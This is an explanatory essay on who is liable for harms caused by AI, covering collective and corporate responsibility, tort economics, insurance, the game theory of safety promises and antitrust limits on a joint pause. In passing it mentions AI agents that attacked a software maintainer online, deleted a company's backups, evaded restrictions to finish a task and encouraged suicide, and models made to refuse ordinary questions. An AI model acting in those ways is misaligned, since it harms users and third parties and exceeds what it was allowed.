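Even when people had control, there may be too many of them to hold any one responsible. The political scientist Dennis Thompson called this "the problem of many hands", as NEBHE's *A Tech Blame Game* recounts. In 1996 the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum listed it as one of four barriers to accountability in a computerised society. The other three are developers' habit of treating bugs as unavoidable, the temptation to blame the computer, and companies' claim to own software without accepting liability for it. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (2022) applies all four to machine learning.

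At an AI developer, different people collect the data, design the tests and set the launch date. Each can be responsible for the result even if, as they may truthfully say, the model would have come out much the same without them. If a board votes seven to two for a reckless launch, for example, all seven bear some responsibility, although no single vote made the difference. List (2019), in *Group Responsibility*, suggests asking whether a person's contribution was a necessary part of some set of causes that was enough to produce the result. Each of the seven votes passes this test because it belongs to a set of five, which is just enough for a majority.

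Nissenbaum's point about bugs is also a good answer to Matthias, who describes errors as an unavoidable feature of machines that learn by trial and error. Even if some errors are unavoidable, it doesn't follow that a particular error was, or that its victim should bear the harm.

NEBHE warns that looking for one culprit can hide the faults of a whole system and make a scapegoat of one person. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame when an automated system fails. According to an article on AIhub, these people also quietly correct the system's mistakes, and the AI gets the credit for being reliable.

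### Can a company deserve blame?

If no employee is to blame, the company may be. List and the philosopher Philip Pettit have argued that some organisations are agents in their own right and can bear responsibility beyond that of their members. One of their examples is the *Herald of Free Enterprise*, a ferry that sank in the English Channel in 1987, killing almost 200 people. An inquiry found sloppiness throughout the ferry company, but nobody was held legally responsible to a degree that matched the disaster.

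List admits that this alone proves nothing about companies. Some harms, such as a freak stampede, may be nobody's fault. An organisation deserves blame only if it can judge right and wrong and act on that judgment, has the relevant information, and controls its choices. A developer with a working safety framework seems to meet these conditions, since it has a procedure for deciding whether a model is too dangerous to release.

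One argument for treating a company as a separate agent concerns how groups reach decisions. List uses the example of a court with three judges, but the argument could also apply to a developer's release committee that approves a model if a majority answers yes to each of three safety questions.

| | Tests adequate? | Safeguards working? | Monitoring ready? | Safe to release? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
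| Manager A | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Manager B | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Manager C | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

Each safety question passes by two votes out of three, so the company releases the model, even though every manager believes the release is unsafe. Because the company has acted on a judgment that none of its managers holds, it is hard to call the decision simply theirs.

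Moen (2023) replies in *Against Corporate Responsibility* that members can vote strategically. Any of the three managers could have stopped the release by changing one yes to a no, so they controlled the outcome and are responsible for it. This argument is convincing for three people who know how the others will vote, but less so for thousands of employees who each see a small part of the work.

Other critics reject the idea of corporate agency more broadly. Velasquez (2003), in *Debunking Corporate Moral Responsibility*, argues that people who attribute intentions to companies misunderstand what it is to act "as if" one had intentions. List's definition of an agent is broad enough that even a thermostat can satisfy it, though he requires much more for moral responsibility. Strudler (2023), in *The Contours of Corporate Moral Agency*, grants that some groups are moral agents but denies that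 corporations are, and concludes that states should stop prosecuting corporations.

The dispute matters most for punishment. Blaming the company need not excuse its managers, because List also holds individuals responsible if they knowingly carried out, authorised or designed what it did. The dispute matters much less for compensation. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Collective Moral Responsibility* describes an arrangement, set out by the philosopher Joel Feinberg, in which a whole group is liable even though some members are not at fault. A developer can owe damages on that basis whether or not it has a mind of its own.

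### Blaming the AI, or whoever deploys it

List thinks that an AI system could in principle be responsible if it met the same conditions as a company, though he doesn't claim that existing systems do. He would allow autonomous AI in high-stakes settings only if the system, or a legal representative, were fit to answer for its actions, backed by money or insurance if necessary. In *Autonomous artificial intelligence and liability*, Da Silva (2022) considers the demand for moral AI too onerous. He also argues that transferring liability to a representative relies on ordinary principles of group responsibility, so AI needs no special ones.

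Making an AI a legal person would not by itself produce any money for victims. Somebody would have to fund it, probably the developer or deployer, and if they put in too little, the victim would bear the rest of the loss. In 2017 a European Parliament report suggested considering a status of "electronic persons" for advanced robots, and the roboticist Noel Sharkey objected that manufacturers were trying to escape responsibility. List replies that a company's legal personhood doesn't absolve its directors. That is true, but people often set up companies precisely to limit what they can lose, so Sharkey's worry is reasonable. For now, AI systems are legally objects wherever the law has ruled on the matter, according to Alexander, Simon and Pinard (2025), in *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?*

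When Air Canada's chatbot promised a customer a discount that the airline would not honour, the airline unsuccessfully argued that the chatbot was a "separate legal entity" responsible for its own actions.

In *AI and Liability*, the security expert Bruce Schneier (2026) generalises from such cases that an AI agent acts for the person or organisation that deploys it, and argues that the law should treat it that way. A company is liable for its human writers' mistakes and bound by contracts that its human agents sign. If using AI removed that responsibility, companies would have a reason to replace people with AI just to escape it.

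This is a good argument about who should pay first, because the victim can go to the organisation that chose to use the agent. It is weaker on prevention and blame, because a deployer can't retrain the model the way an employer can train a human worker. The deployer is more like a business that hires a temporary worker from an agency that has taught thousands of others the same bad habit. The business should compensate the customer and then be able to recover the money from the agency. Where the developer runs the product itself, as Google does with its AI search summaries, Schneier's rule makes the developer pay directly.

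The rule is harsher on individuals. If Heyneman deployed the agent, he might owe the full 24,000 francs, at least if the organisers had good reason to think it could make commitments on his behalf. Schneier raises a similar problem with the shopping agents that Visa and OpenAI are building, and asks whether Visa will take responsibility for purchases a customer did not want. Visa probably should if the customer chose only what to look for and the companies decided how much the agent could spend without asking.

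## Economic models of liability

If Visa had to pay for purchases its customers didn't want, it would have a good reason to make its shopping agents ask before buying. Economists model this effect by treating damages as the price of causing harm and working out how much care a company would take under each legal rule. Their models show that a rule that sounds tough on developers can give some of them less reason to be careful, but the models don't help in deciding who deserves blame.

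### Externalities and the cheapest precaution

An externality is a cost or benefit that falls on someone outside a transaction. In AXRP's *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil* (2024), a podcast interview, the law professor Gabriel Weil gives the example of a product that OpenAI sells to a customer but that might harm someone else. The price doesn't reflect that risk, so neither the seller nor the buyer has enough reason to reduce it. Third parties, such as the software maintainer whom a coding agent attacked online, can't protect themselves by switching to a competitor as customers can. Weil (2025) argues in *The Case for AI Liability* that companies will spend too little on protecting third parties unless the law makes them pay for the harm.

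That leaves open which company should pay. In *The Costs of Accidents* (1970), the legal scholar Guido Calabresi proposed that it should be the "cheapest cost avoider", the party that could have prevented the accident at the lowest cost. Suppose the cloud host Railway could have put PocketOS's backups out of the agent's reach for $1,000, while Anthropic would have had to spend $5 million retraining its model. Under this rule, Railway should bear the loss, even if the agent made the worse mistake. But if 10,000 hosts would each have to spend $1,000 to guard against the same fault, their precautions would cost $10 million, and Anthropic could prevent it for less.

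Developers will often be the cheapest cost avoiders for faults that recur across deployments, and deployers for dangers specific to one business. Assigning liability to the cheapest cost avoider is less useful when two companies should each take a small precaution, because making only one of them pay gives the other no reason to act.

### How much testing is enough?

The best-known test of reasonable care comes from Learned Hand, the judge who also wrote the opinion in *The T.J. Hooper*. In a 1947 case about a barge that broke loose in New York Harbor with nobody aboard, he compared the burden of a precaution (B) with the probability of the accident (P) multiplied by the loss it would cause (L). A company is careless if it leaves out a precaution for which

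B < P × L

In a hypothetical case, a developer's new model could cause a $200 million accident. The developer can release the model as it is or pay for one of two extra testing programmes. The expected harm is the probability of the accident multiplied by $200 million.

| Spending on extra testing | Probability of the accident | Expected harm | Testing plus expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 5% | $10m | $10m |
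| $2m | 2% | $4m | $6m |
| $6m | 1% | $2m | $8m |

Spending $2 million is best because it has the lowest total cost. The Hand formula gives the same answer when applied one step at a time. The first $2 million reduces the expected harm by $6 million, so a careful developer would spend it. The next $4 million reduces the expected harm by only $2 million, so a careful developer could decline. Accepting the remaining 2% chance of a very bad accident may seem callous, but the same $4 million might prevent more harm elsewhere.

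The developer's choice depends on what it would have to pay. With no liability, it skips the testing, because it would pay for the testing but not for the accident. Under strict liability, it pays for the harm whatever precautions it took, so its costs are the totals in the table and it spends $2 million on testing. Under negligence, it also spends $2 million, assuming the court applies the formula correctly, because that much testing frees it from damages. Skipping the testing would cost it $10 million on average, and the larger programme would bring no further protection.

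In this example, the developer therefore takes the same care under strict liability as under negligence. The remaining $4 million of expected harm falls on the developer under strict liability and on the victims under negligence.

### When the developer cannot pay

Now suppose the developer has only $50 million. If the accident happens, the developer goes bankrupt and pays a quarter of the loss. The next table shows the developer's own expected costs, with the best choice under each rule in bold.

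| Spending on extra testing | Strict liability, can pay in full | Negligence, can pay in full | Strict liability, $50m in assets | Negligence, $50m in assets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $10m | $10m | **$2.5m** | $2.5m |
| $2m | **$6m** | **$2m** | $3m | **$2m** |
| $6m | $8m | $6m | $6.5m | $6m |

Under strict liability, the developer now skips the testing, because spending $2 million would reduce its expected damages by only $1.5 million, from $2.5 million to $1 million. Most of the benefit would go to victims it could never have paid anyway. Under negligence, the same $2 million removes its liability altogether, so testing is still worthwhile.

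A company is judgment-proof if it can't pay the damages a court would award, so the threat of damages doesn't fully deter it. The economist Steven Shavell named this the judgment-proof problem in 1986. It can affect even very large developers if the possible harm is large enough, and Character.AI's bankruptcy in October 2026 shows that AI companies facing lawsuits can run out of money. The Future of Life Institute (2026), a campaign group, has drafted a model bill that would apply strict liability only to catastrophes, such as $1 billion or more of property damage. Developers are least likely to be able to pay damages in these cases.

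In the 2026 article *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, the law professor Ketan Ramakrishnan makes the judgment-proof problem part of his case for negligence. He adds that negligence strengthens the position of a company's lawyers because they can tell managers that good testing may save the company from ruin, an argument they can't make under strict liability.

Negligence has the same weakness in a milder form, however. In the example above, it stops working if the developer has less than $40 million, compared with about $67 million for strict liability. One of Ramakrishnan's own illustrations runs into this difficulty. A developer with $5 billion could cause $200 billion of harm, and it can choose between three safety programmes:

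- A basic programme costs $10 million and leaves a 1% risk.
- An advanced programme costs $50 million and leaves a 0.5% risk.
- A comprehensive programme costs $200 million and leaves a 0.1% risk.

Ramakrishnan argues that negligence liability gives the developer a significant incentive to choose one of the better programmes. It would lead the developer to buy the advanced programme if the court considered that sufficient, but not the comprehensive one. The comprehensive programme is by far the best for society, with a total expected cost of $400 million against about $2 billion for the basic one. But even if the court required it, the basic programme would cost the developer less, averaging $60 million, with $10 million for the programme and $50 million from a 1% chance of losing $5 billion.

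Liability may also make a company more reckless after an accident. Ramakrishnan describes a developer that has already caused more harm than it can pay for and is waiting for the trial. It has little left to lose, so it may release something even riskier in the hope of earning enough to survive.

### What the arithmetic takes for granted

These results depend on the court setting the right standard. If it wrongly required $6 million of testing in the first example, the developer with $50 million would do no testing, because complying would cost more than the $2.5 million it expects to lose by not complying. An overcautious court could therefore make a developer with few assets less careful.

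The figures also depend on every victim suing and winning. If victims recovered their losses in only one case out of four, a rich developer would behave the same way as the one with $50 million. This could easily happen with AI, because many victims won't know which model harmed them, or that a model was involved.

The least realistic assumption is that everyone knows the probabilities. If the risk without extra testing were 3% rather than 5%, the $2 million programme would only just pay for itself. Neither a developer releasing a new kind of agent nor a court can usually tell those two risks apart. Some losses, such as a death, are also hard to express in dollars.

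An economic model of liability can prove that one rule gives a stronger incentive than another under stated conditions, but finding out whether managers respond to that incentive takes evidence from industries where the law has changed.

### Weil's case for strict liability

Weil is the best-known advocate of strict liability for AI developers. In 2024, Ramakrishnan and two colleagues argued that lawsuits should mainly fill the gaps until regulation arrived. Weil replied in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (2024) that liability should come first because it deals directly with the central problem, the risk developers impose on others.

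A regulator has to decide in advance which precautions to require, but experts disagree widely about how dangerous AI is. Part of Weil's argument is that strict liability doesn't require anyone to settle that dispute. A developer that believes its model is safe can release it and expect to pay little, but it pays a lot if it turns out to be wrong. The developer also has most of the expertise, so Weil wants it to have a financial reason to look for precautions that no regulator has thought of.

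Weil also thinks that courts ask too narrow a question in negligence cases. If the driver of an SUV hits a pedestrian, the court asks whether the driver was drunk, speeding or texting, but not whether the trip was worth the risk or whether a lighter car would have done. He expects courts to treat AI the same way, checking whether the developer used established safety techniques but not whether it should have built such a system at all.

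Economists call a developer's decision about how much to test a model a choice of care, and its decision about whether to release the model a choice of activity level. Suppose a developer can pay any damages in full and expects to earn $5 million from a model before paying for testing or damages. Under negligence, it spends $2 million on testing, owes no damages and releases the model, keeping $3 million. Under strict liability, it would also pay an average of $4 million in damages and lose $1 million overall, so it doesn't release the model. This difference matters most when no amount of care can remove the danger. In *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way*, Porcaro (2026) considers some of the risk that advanced AI creates for digital infrastructure impossible to remove through care.

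Ramakrishnan argues that negligence is broader than this, because a court can find that releasing a product was itself careless. American courts have said this of drugs too harmful for anyone to take. In a 1951 English case, the judge Lord Reid said that people shouldn't play cricket on a ground at all if they can't do so without creating a substantial risk. Ramakrishnan also found no case in which an AI developer had argued in its defence that its model's dangerous behaviour was impossible to predict or prevent. Developers have instead argued that they took reasonable precautions.

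This is a good answer for a model that is plainly too dangerous to release, but it is less convincing for the developer with $5 million of earnings, whose model is useful and only slightly too risky. To find that release careless, a court would have to add up all the benefits and harms of a product with thousands of uses, and Ramakrishnan accepts that courts sometimes refuse to make such judgments.

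### Benefits that go to other people

The example so far counts only the benefits that the developer captures as earnings. If other people gain $3 million from the model beyond what they pay for it, its total benefits are $8 million and its total costs are $6 million. Releasing the model would make society better off, but strict liability still leads the developer to withhold it.

Ramakrishnan's main objection is that strict liability makes developers pay for all the harm they cause, even though they receive only part of the benefit they create. The gap between the benefit they create and the part they receive is probably large for a general-purpose model, which may help a doctor find a rare disease or teach someone to program. Under a fully general rule of strict liability, the developer would have to pay if the new programmer used those skills to steal from a cryptocurrency wallet.

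The effect would extend to individual answers. Ramakrishnan imagines a developer deciding how freely its model should discuss safe and unsafe doses of a common medicine. If the developer had to pay damages whenever someone used the answer to harm themselves, it would make the model refuse too often, including when people asked ordinary questions. He thinks liability has probably driven useful vaccines off the market in much the same way.

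Shavell and Weil have both proposed subsidies to solve this problem. The developer would pay for all the harm, and the government would pay the developer for the benefits it can't capture. This works in theory, but Ramakrishnan points out that a general grant wouldn't change the developer's decision about the medicine, because refusing to answer would still be cheaper. The government would have to reward particular answers in particular circumstances, which seems too complicated to be practical.

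Weil replies that fears about innovation are exaggerated, since companies will have strong reasons to invest in AI even if they pay for all the harm it causes. Steelmakers, after all, should pay for their pollution even though steel is useful. He may be right about AI as a whole, but a developer could drop the free medical answers and still make excellent profits, so his reply does not fully answer the objection. Nobody has measured how the uncaptured benefits compare with the harm, and we can't work out which is larger from the models alone.

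The two professors are closer to agreement on cases in which a model clearly malfunctions, for instance by encouraging a user to commit suicide. Ramakrishnan would let a jury infer from the malfunction itself that the developer had been careless, so the victim wouldn't have to identify the missing precaution. He also considers a stronger version, in which the developer would lose unless it could prove it had taken reasonable care. Victims would then win many of the cases they would win under strict liability, but developers would still have a reason to test, because a careful one might avoid damages.

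### Punitive damages for disasters nobody could pay for

Strict liability alone does not address harms that no lawsuit could remedy. Weil says these include human extinction, disasters that would stop the courts from functioning, and losses too large for any company or insurer to cover. He proposes punitive damages, which courts award on top of compensation for the victim's loss in order to punish or deter. If a model caused an accident that could easily have been much worse, the developer would pay for the risk of the worse outcome as well as the actual harm.

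AXRP has Weil's explanation of how to calculate the amount. The court would estimate the expected harm from the uninsurable disasters and spread it over the cases in which victims can sue. As a formula, this is roughly

punitive damages per case = (probability of the disaster × its cost) ÷ expected number of smaller cases

In Weil's example, a model has a 1 in 10,000 chance of killing a million people. That is 100 expected deaths, or $1 billion at the $10 million per life that US regulators use. If the developer could expect five smaller cases to arise from the same weakness, it would pay $200 million in punitive damages in each.

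But Weil's example also includes a one in a million chance of human extinction. With about eight billion people alive, this adds 8,000 expected deaths, valued at $80 billion, and raises the punitive damages to about $16 billion per case. According to Weil, insurance policies tended to stop at around $10 billion in 2024. Whether a developer pays a large bill or goes bankrupt could therefore depend on a tiny probability that nobody can measure, and bankruptcy would bring back the judgment-proof problem.

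Weil accepts that juries would estimate these risks badly. After hearing experts from each side, a jury would have to decide how dangerous the developer should have thought the model was at release. He argues that individual errors don't matter much as long as juries aren't biased in one direction, because developers respond to what they expect to pay on average. This is true of a company that can survive a bad verdict. It also seems optimistic to expect no bias from jurors who have just heard in detail how the model went wrong, though Weil does warn against reading too much into the accident.

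The court would also have to decide which accidents warrant larger damages. Weil would add the most when the precautions that would have prevented the accident would also have reduced the risk of disaster. An accident caused by an agent evading its restrictions to finish a task might qualify, but one caused by a chatbot giving the wrong train time would not.

American courts couldn't simply adopt this scheme, because they award punitive damages only for malice or recklessness, and the Constitution limits how large these can be relative to the victim's own loss. In an October article, *Liability Could Rein In Rogue AI Agents. Current Law Falls Short*, Weil (2026) again calls for changes that would make AI companies liable for catastrophic risks as well as for the conduct of their systems.

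### The disclosure problem

A developer that discovers a danger in its own model also creates evidence against itself. A victim's lawyers can use the finding to show that the model was capable of causing the harm and that the company knew of the danger, which may lead to punitive damages. Ramakrishnan argues that the threat of lawsuits therefore discourages developers from looking for risks and from telling anyone what they find. Makers of toxic chemicals have long had the same incentive.

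Testing can also help a developer prove that it was careful, but Ramakrishnan considers the problem unusually serious for AI. Regulators can order carmakers and chemical companies to test their products or report dangers, but he sees no comparable system for AI developers. Society also depends heavily on those developers to find the risks, since they employ most of the people who understand the newest models.

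Strict liability would remove some of the legal risk a company takes on by learning about its model's dangers, because victims would no longer have to prove that the company had been careless. But evidence that the model caused the harm would become more damaging, since it might be all a victim needed to win, and proof of recklessness could still increase the award. Weil's punitive damages might add to the risk of documenting dangers. If an engineer estimated a 1 in 10,000 chance of disaster in an internal report, the victim's lawyers could use that figure in the formula.

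Ramakrishnan suggests several ways to penalize developers for remaining ignorant of the harm their models could cause. A developer that lost a case could owe extra damages if it had failed to look for the harm, had not disclosed it, or had not hired independent evaluators. After a catastrophe, its directors could be personally liable for not hiring evaluators. These penalties would improve developers' incentives, but a developer might still decide that it was safer not to know about the harm, because the penalties apply only after someone has been hurt, traced the harm to a model and won in court.

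For this reason, Ramakrishnan concludes that governments should require developers to investigate their risks and should give independent experts the power to check. In 2024 he argued in the *Wall Street Journal* that tort law was the best way to regulate AI, partly because highly dangerous capabilities had not yet emerged. He now thinks they are emerging. Weil doesn't oppose such rules, provided they leave victims free to sue, so the two disagree mainly about whether to rely more on liability or on regulation.

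### Doubts about courts and open models

Both theories place heavy demands on judges and juries. Dean Ball, a policy writer who doubts that courts should govern AI, likens today's supporters of liability to earlier generations of tort reformers, who also believed they were doing good. But in *How Should AI Liability Work?*, an article in his newsletter Hyperdimensional, he grants that these supporters have a point. He asks whether individuals and small businesses with little technical expertise should bear all the risk as firms let AI make bigger decisions.

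Another critic, the legal scholar Kevin Frazier, thinks that judges lack the expertise to apply liability consistently, and that different rules in each state would hurt small developers most. Weil answers that strict liability needs less expertise than other systems, because the court has to decide whether the model caused the harm, but not how the company should have built it.

That is a fair defence of ordinary damages under strict liability, but it doesn't extend to Weil's punitive damages, for which a jury would have to estimate the probability of a disaster that never happened. Negligence falls in between. Ramakrishnan notes that courts don't need to understand a driver's brain to decide whether a firm trained its drivers properly, and that they could likewise judge a developer by its policies, release decisions and accident rates.

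Models that anyone can download are a harder case. Once a developer publishes a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves), the developer can't monitor what people do with the model or correct it. Strict liability could make the developer pay for the acts of strangers, even though it may have earned nothing from the model, and might end such releases. Outside researchers would then lose the access they need to study how models work, and a few large companies might control the technology.

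The forum post *We should push for no-fault liability for actions taken by AI* proposes that whoever deploys a model be liable for what it does. This would work well if a bank ran a downloaded model that harmed the bank's customers. It wouldn't help the victims of an anonymous hacker, or of a terrorist group with no assets within a court's reach. In those cases, the victims bear the loss unless the developer pays.

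Strict liability might also encourage developers to release open models as a way to avoid liability. When a developer runs a model on its own computers, its logs can show who used it for a cyberattack, but if the attackers ran a downloaded copy, victims may never prove which model the attackers used, and the developer escapes liability. Ramakrishnan sees this as favouring negligence, because a court could treat the riskier form of release as careless if the developer had no good reason for it. Negligence only partly solves the problem, because victims would still have to connect the attack to the model.

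### Insurance

Most countries make drivers buy insurance so that their victims can collect, and a legislature could require the same of AI developers. Suppose it required the developer with $50 million to insure itself against the full $200 million loss under strict liability. Leaving aside the insurer's costs and profit, the premium would be $10 million without extra testing and $4 million if the developer spent $2 million on it. The developer would then pay a total of $10 million without the extra testing or $6 million with it, so it would do the testing.

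Liability insurance encourages safety only if the insurer can tell how well the developer has tested. If the insurer charged every developer the same premium, they would have no reason to spend anything on safety, although their victims would still receive compensation.

*Insuring emerging risks from AI* (Weil, Pistillo and colleagues, 2024), written partly by people from a Japanese insurance company, favours compulsory insurance for some uses of AI, with premiums that depend on safety standards and certification. In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic AI Risk*, a talk at Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, Weil proposed that the amount of cover should increase with a model's dangerous capabilities. A developer would then have to persuade an insurer that its most powerful model was safe enough to cover at a price the developer could afford.

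Insurers normally rely on many separate accidents, so that premiums from customers without losses pay for the losses of others. AI may not fit this pattern. Weil and colleagues warn that many products may depend on a single model, so one fault could produce thousands of claims at once. They also expect the worst accidents to cost hundreds of billions of dollars, which would test the limits of what anyone can insure. They want punitive damages to cover the risks beyond those limits.

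In practice, many insurers have been moving away from covering AI risks. In January 2026, Verisk, which drafts standard policies for American insurers, began offering them optional clauses that exclude harm caused by generative AI from general liability cover. A business whose policy includes such a clause may not be covered by its ordinary insurance if its chatbot injures someone. Some specialists do sell cover for AI. In 2025, for instance, the startup Armilla began offering policies through Lloyd's of London that pay out if a chatbot performs worse than expected and causes a loss.

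*The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (Allen, 2026) proposes government measures to strengthen the insurance market, because businesses may hesitate to adopt AI they can't insure. The trade article *Who is liable when AI goes rogue?* (Douglas) points out that it is hard to foresee how models will fail and to establish what caused the harm. Insurers' caution is understandable, since they have to do both to set a sensible price. If a government made insurance compulsory before insurers were willing to sell it, the requirement would effectively ban any developer that couldn't find cover.

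Developers could also insure each other. Dattani (2026), in *Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk*, suggests a mutual insurer, owned by the frontier AI companies, that would enforce safety standards, review incidents and pay for shared safety research. Each company would have money at stake in the others' conduct, and its engineers would understand the risks better than an ordinary insurer. But if five companies put in $10 billion each, the $50 billion would cover 250 accidents like the one in the example but only a quarter of a $200 billion disaster. The companies would also be judging the work of their closest competitors, who might be reluctant to show them anything important.

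## Economic models of voluntary promises and regulation

The members of a mutual insurer would have to trust each other to keep spending on safety after joining. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, helps explain why that trust is fragile even between companies that mean well.

### Why a sincere promise can fail

Suppose two developers, A and B, promise to spend an extra three months testing every new model. Each can keep the promise or break it and release early. Each number below measures how good an outcome is for one company, counting its profits and whatever value its managers place on safety.

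| | B keeps the promise | B breaks the promise |
|---|---|---|
| **A keeps the promise** | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 1, B gets 4 |
| **A breaks the promise** | A gets 4, B gets 1 | A gets 2, B gets 2 |

Suppose two developers, A and B, have each promised to follow a safety standard. If B keeps its promise, A gets a payoff of 4 by breaking its own and 3 by keeping it. If B breaks its promise, A gets 2 by breaking its own and 1 by keeping it. A does better by breaking its promise whatever B does, and the same is true for B. Both end up with 2, although each would have got 3 if both had kept their promises. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma, and Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) applies the term to the leading American developers.

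This can happen even if both companies are honest. A's managers may have intended to do the testing when they made the promise. Then they hear that B is about to release its model. If they waited, they would lose customers, and an untested model would still reach the market.

If a company that breaks its promise faces a penalty of 2 with probability q, its average payoff from breaking falls by 2q. If B keeps its promise, A gets an average of 4 − 2q by breaking its own and 3 by keeping it. If B breaks its promise, A gets an average of 2 − 2q by breaking and 1 by keeping. So when q is above one half, a company does better by keeping its promise, whatever its rival does.

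More generally, the penalty multiplied by its probability has to exceed the gain from breaking the promise, which is 1 here. A penalty of 10 would work even if companies paid it only slightly more than one time in ten. The Seoul commitments set no penalty at all, and outsiders often can't see whether a company has run a test properly, so both numbers may be low. (How often companies actually keep their promises is a question for auditors.)

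The penalty must also apply to A's rival, B. If only A faces it, A keeps its promise and gets 1, while B releases early and gets 4.

### What can replace a penalty

Developers release new models several times a year, so they face the same choice repeatedly. Suppose each company keeps its promise until the other breaks it, after which neither keeps it again. A company that breaks its promise gains 1 now (4 instead of 3) but loses 1 in every later round (2 instead of 3). If it values each round at a fraction d of the round before, its future losses add up to d ÷ (1 − d), which is more than the gain of 1 when d is above one half. A company this patient would keep its promise without a regulator.

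This is less reassuring for AI than for most industries. A company that expects its next model to give it a lasting lead has little reason to care about later rounds, and developers who think they are close to automating AI research may expect such a lead. The threat also works only if rivals notice a breach. Carrying it out means both companies test less, so the public bears much of the punishment.

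A company may also keep its promises because breaking them would hurt its reputation. Customers can enforce some promises this way, since a business that buys a coding agent cares whether the agent deletes its databases. The business has much less reason to care whether the developer tested if the model could help someone build biological weapons, because it doesn't expect to be the victim. Reputation therefore protects third parties less well than it protects buyers.

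Employees can see much more than customers, and the best researchers are hard to replace. Jan Leike, who had led work at OpenAI on making advanced AI follow human intentions, said publicly when he left in 2024 that safety had "taken a back seat to shiny products". In September 2026 a researcher resigned from Anthropic with a warning about the danger to humanity. *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (Huamani and Chan, 2026) reports that within days the heads of several leading developers were calling for a slowdown. The resignation may have helped prompt those calls, but the intrusion into Hugging Face had already alarmed some of the same executives. Employees who own shares also stand to lose money if their company falls behind.

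The threat of regulation is not always enough to make companies keep their promises. Suppose that a breach by either company leads to a law that lowers each company's payoff by 1.5. If B keeps its promise, A now gets 3 by keeping its own and 2.5 by breaking it, so A keeps its promise. But if A expects B to break its promise, A expects the law to pass anyway and is better off breaking its own promise too. The threat therefore works when the companies already trust each other. They also have to believe that regulation will follow a breach, and in September President Trump publicly rejected calls to regulate AI.

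### A model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (2013), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, is the best-known formal model of an AI race. Several teams compete to build the first AI powerful enough to transform the world. Each team chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1, which is also the probability that its AI will cause no disaster if it wins. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest ability minus safety wins.

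Each team values its own safe win at 1, a rival's safe win at 1 − e, and a disaster at 0, where e measures the enmity between the teams. If e is 0, the teams don't mind who wins, and if e is 1, they consider losing as bad as a disaster.

If two teams know each other's abilities, the result is simple. Call the stronger team's lead in ability Δ. The weaker team can overtake only by cutting its own safety to just below s − Δ, where s is the leader's safety. That gives it an expected value of about s − Δ, compared with (1 − e)s if it lets the leader win. Overtaking is worthwhile when s is greater than Δ ÷ e, so the leader can't afford to be more careful than

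s = Δ ÷ e

up to a maximum of 1. With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 1, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.2, and there is an 80% chance of disaster. If the enmity falls to 0.5, the chance of disaster falls to 60%. At 0.2 or below, the leader takes every precaution.

Armstrong and his colleagues found that extra teams can also make a disaster more likely, as can better information about everyone's abilities. Knowing that a rival is close behind gives a team a reason to cut corners. This is a reason for caution about promises to disclose what AI models can do, such as the one in the Paris declaration. Their model doesn't include rivals checking each other's precautions, so the finding doesn't count against allowing such checks.

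The model has a single race with one winner, and only the winner's carelessness matters. That may be a fair simplification of a race to automate AI research, but it describes ordinary products badly, because several companies can sell them at once and each can harm people.

### "Pacing the Frontier" and antitrust law

In 2026, the developers began to describe their position in similar terms. Anthropic wrote in June that it expected to slow down or pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same. On 28 July, more than 1,200 employees of AI companies published a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". According to Fortune (2026), the signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta.

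The letter, reprinted by the blogger thezvi in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". It did not ask anyone to slow down yet. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed it. By a rough count, about 10% of Anthropic's staff, 3% of OpenAI's and 2% of Google DeepMind's signed. The signatories included many senior employees.

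Anthropic's offer doesn't fit the promise game above, in which a company does best by breaking its promise when its rival keeps its own. Perhaps Anthropic's managers would rather slow down together with rivals than race ahead alone. If the payoff for being the only company to break its promise were 2.5 instead of 4, each company would keep its promise as long as it was confident that the other would. Reliable verification might then be enough, without any penalty. But outsiders can't observe managers' preferences, and a company that planned to cheat would have good reason to make the same offer.

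American antitrust law makes such an agreement risky even for companies that intend to keep it. The same table of payoffs could describe two companies that promise each other to keep their prices high, and antitrust law exists partly to make such promises fail. The Sherman Act prohibits agreements in restraint of trade. Courts weigh the benefits of most agreements between competitors against the harms, but they condemn a few kinds without considering any justification. Agreements to limit output are one of these kinds, and Felstead (2026) argues in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that a court could view a joint pause in AI development as an agreement to limit output.

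Safety may be a poor defence in an antitrust case. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an association of engineers defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to dangerous work. The Supreme Court rejected the argument that competition itself could be dangerous. Felstead thinks a court might treat AI more leniently, since the risks are catastrophic and fall mostly on people outside any transaction, but a company's lawyers could hardly rely on that.

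A developer can lawfully pause on its own because it has made no agreement with anyone else. If companies agree to pause together, the antitrust risk grows as they add duties to notify each other, inspections and consequences for cheating. These features would make a joint pause work, but they are also good evidence of an illegal agreement. Felstead considers it safer for each company to sign a separate contract with an auditor, who would run the tests and trigger the pauses. But one company's failed test could still delay a competitor's product, so some risk would remain. Companies that lose an antitrust case can owe three times the harm they caused.

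Amodei raised the problem himself on 12 September, in an essay that proposed a coordinated slowdown. He asked the government to mediate or at least to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI publicly supported his proposals that day. Six days later, four subscribers to the companies' chatbots sued them, alleging an illegal agreement that would reduce the value of a subscription (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). A few public statements may well not amount to an agreement, but a company considering a signed agreement would now expect to be sued.

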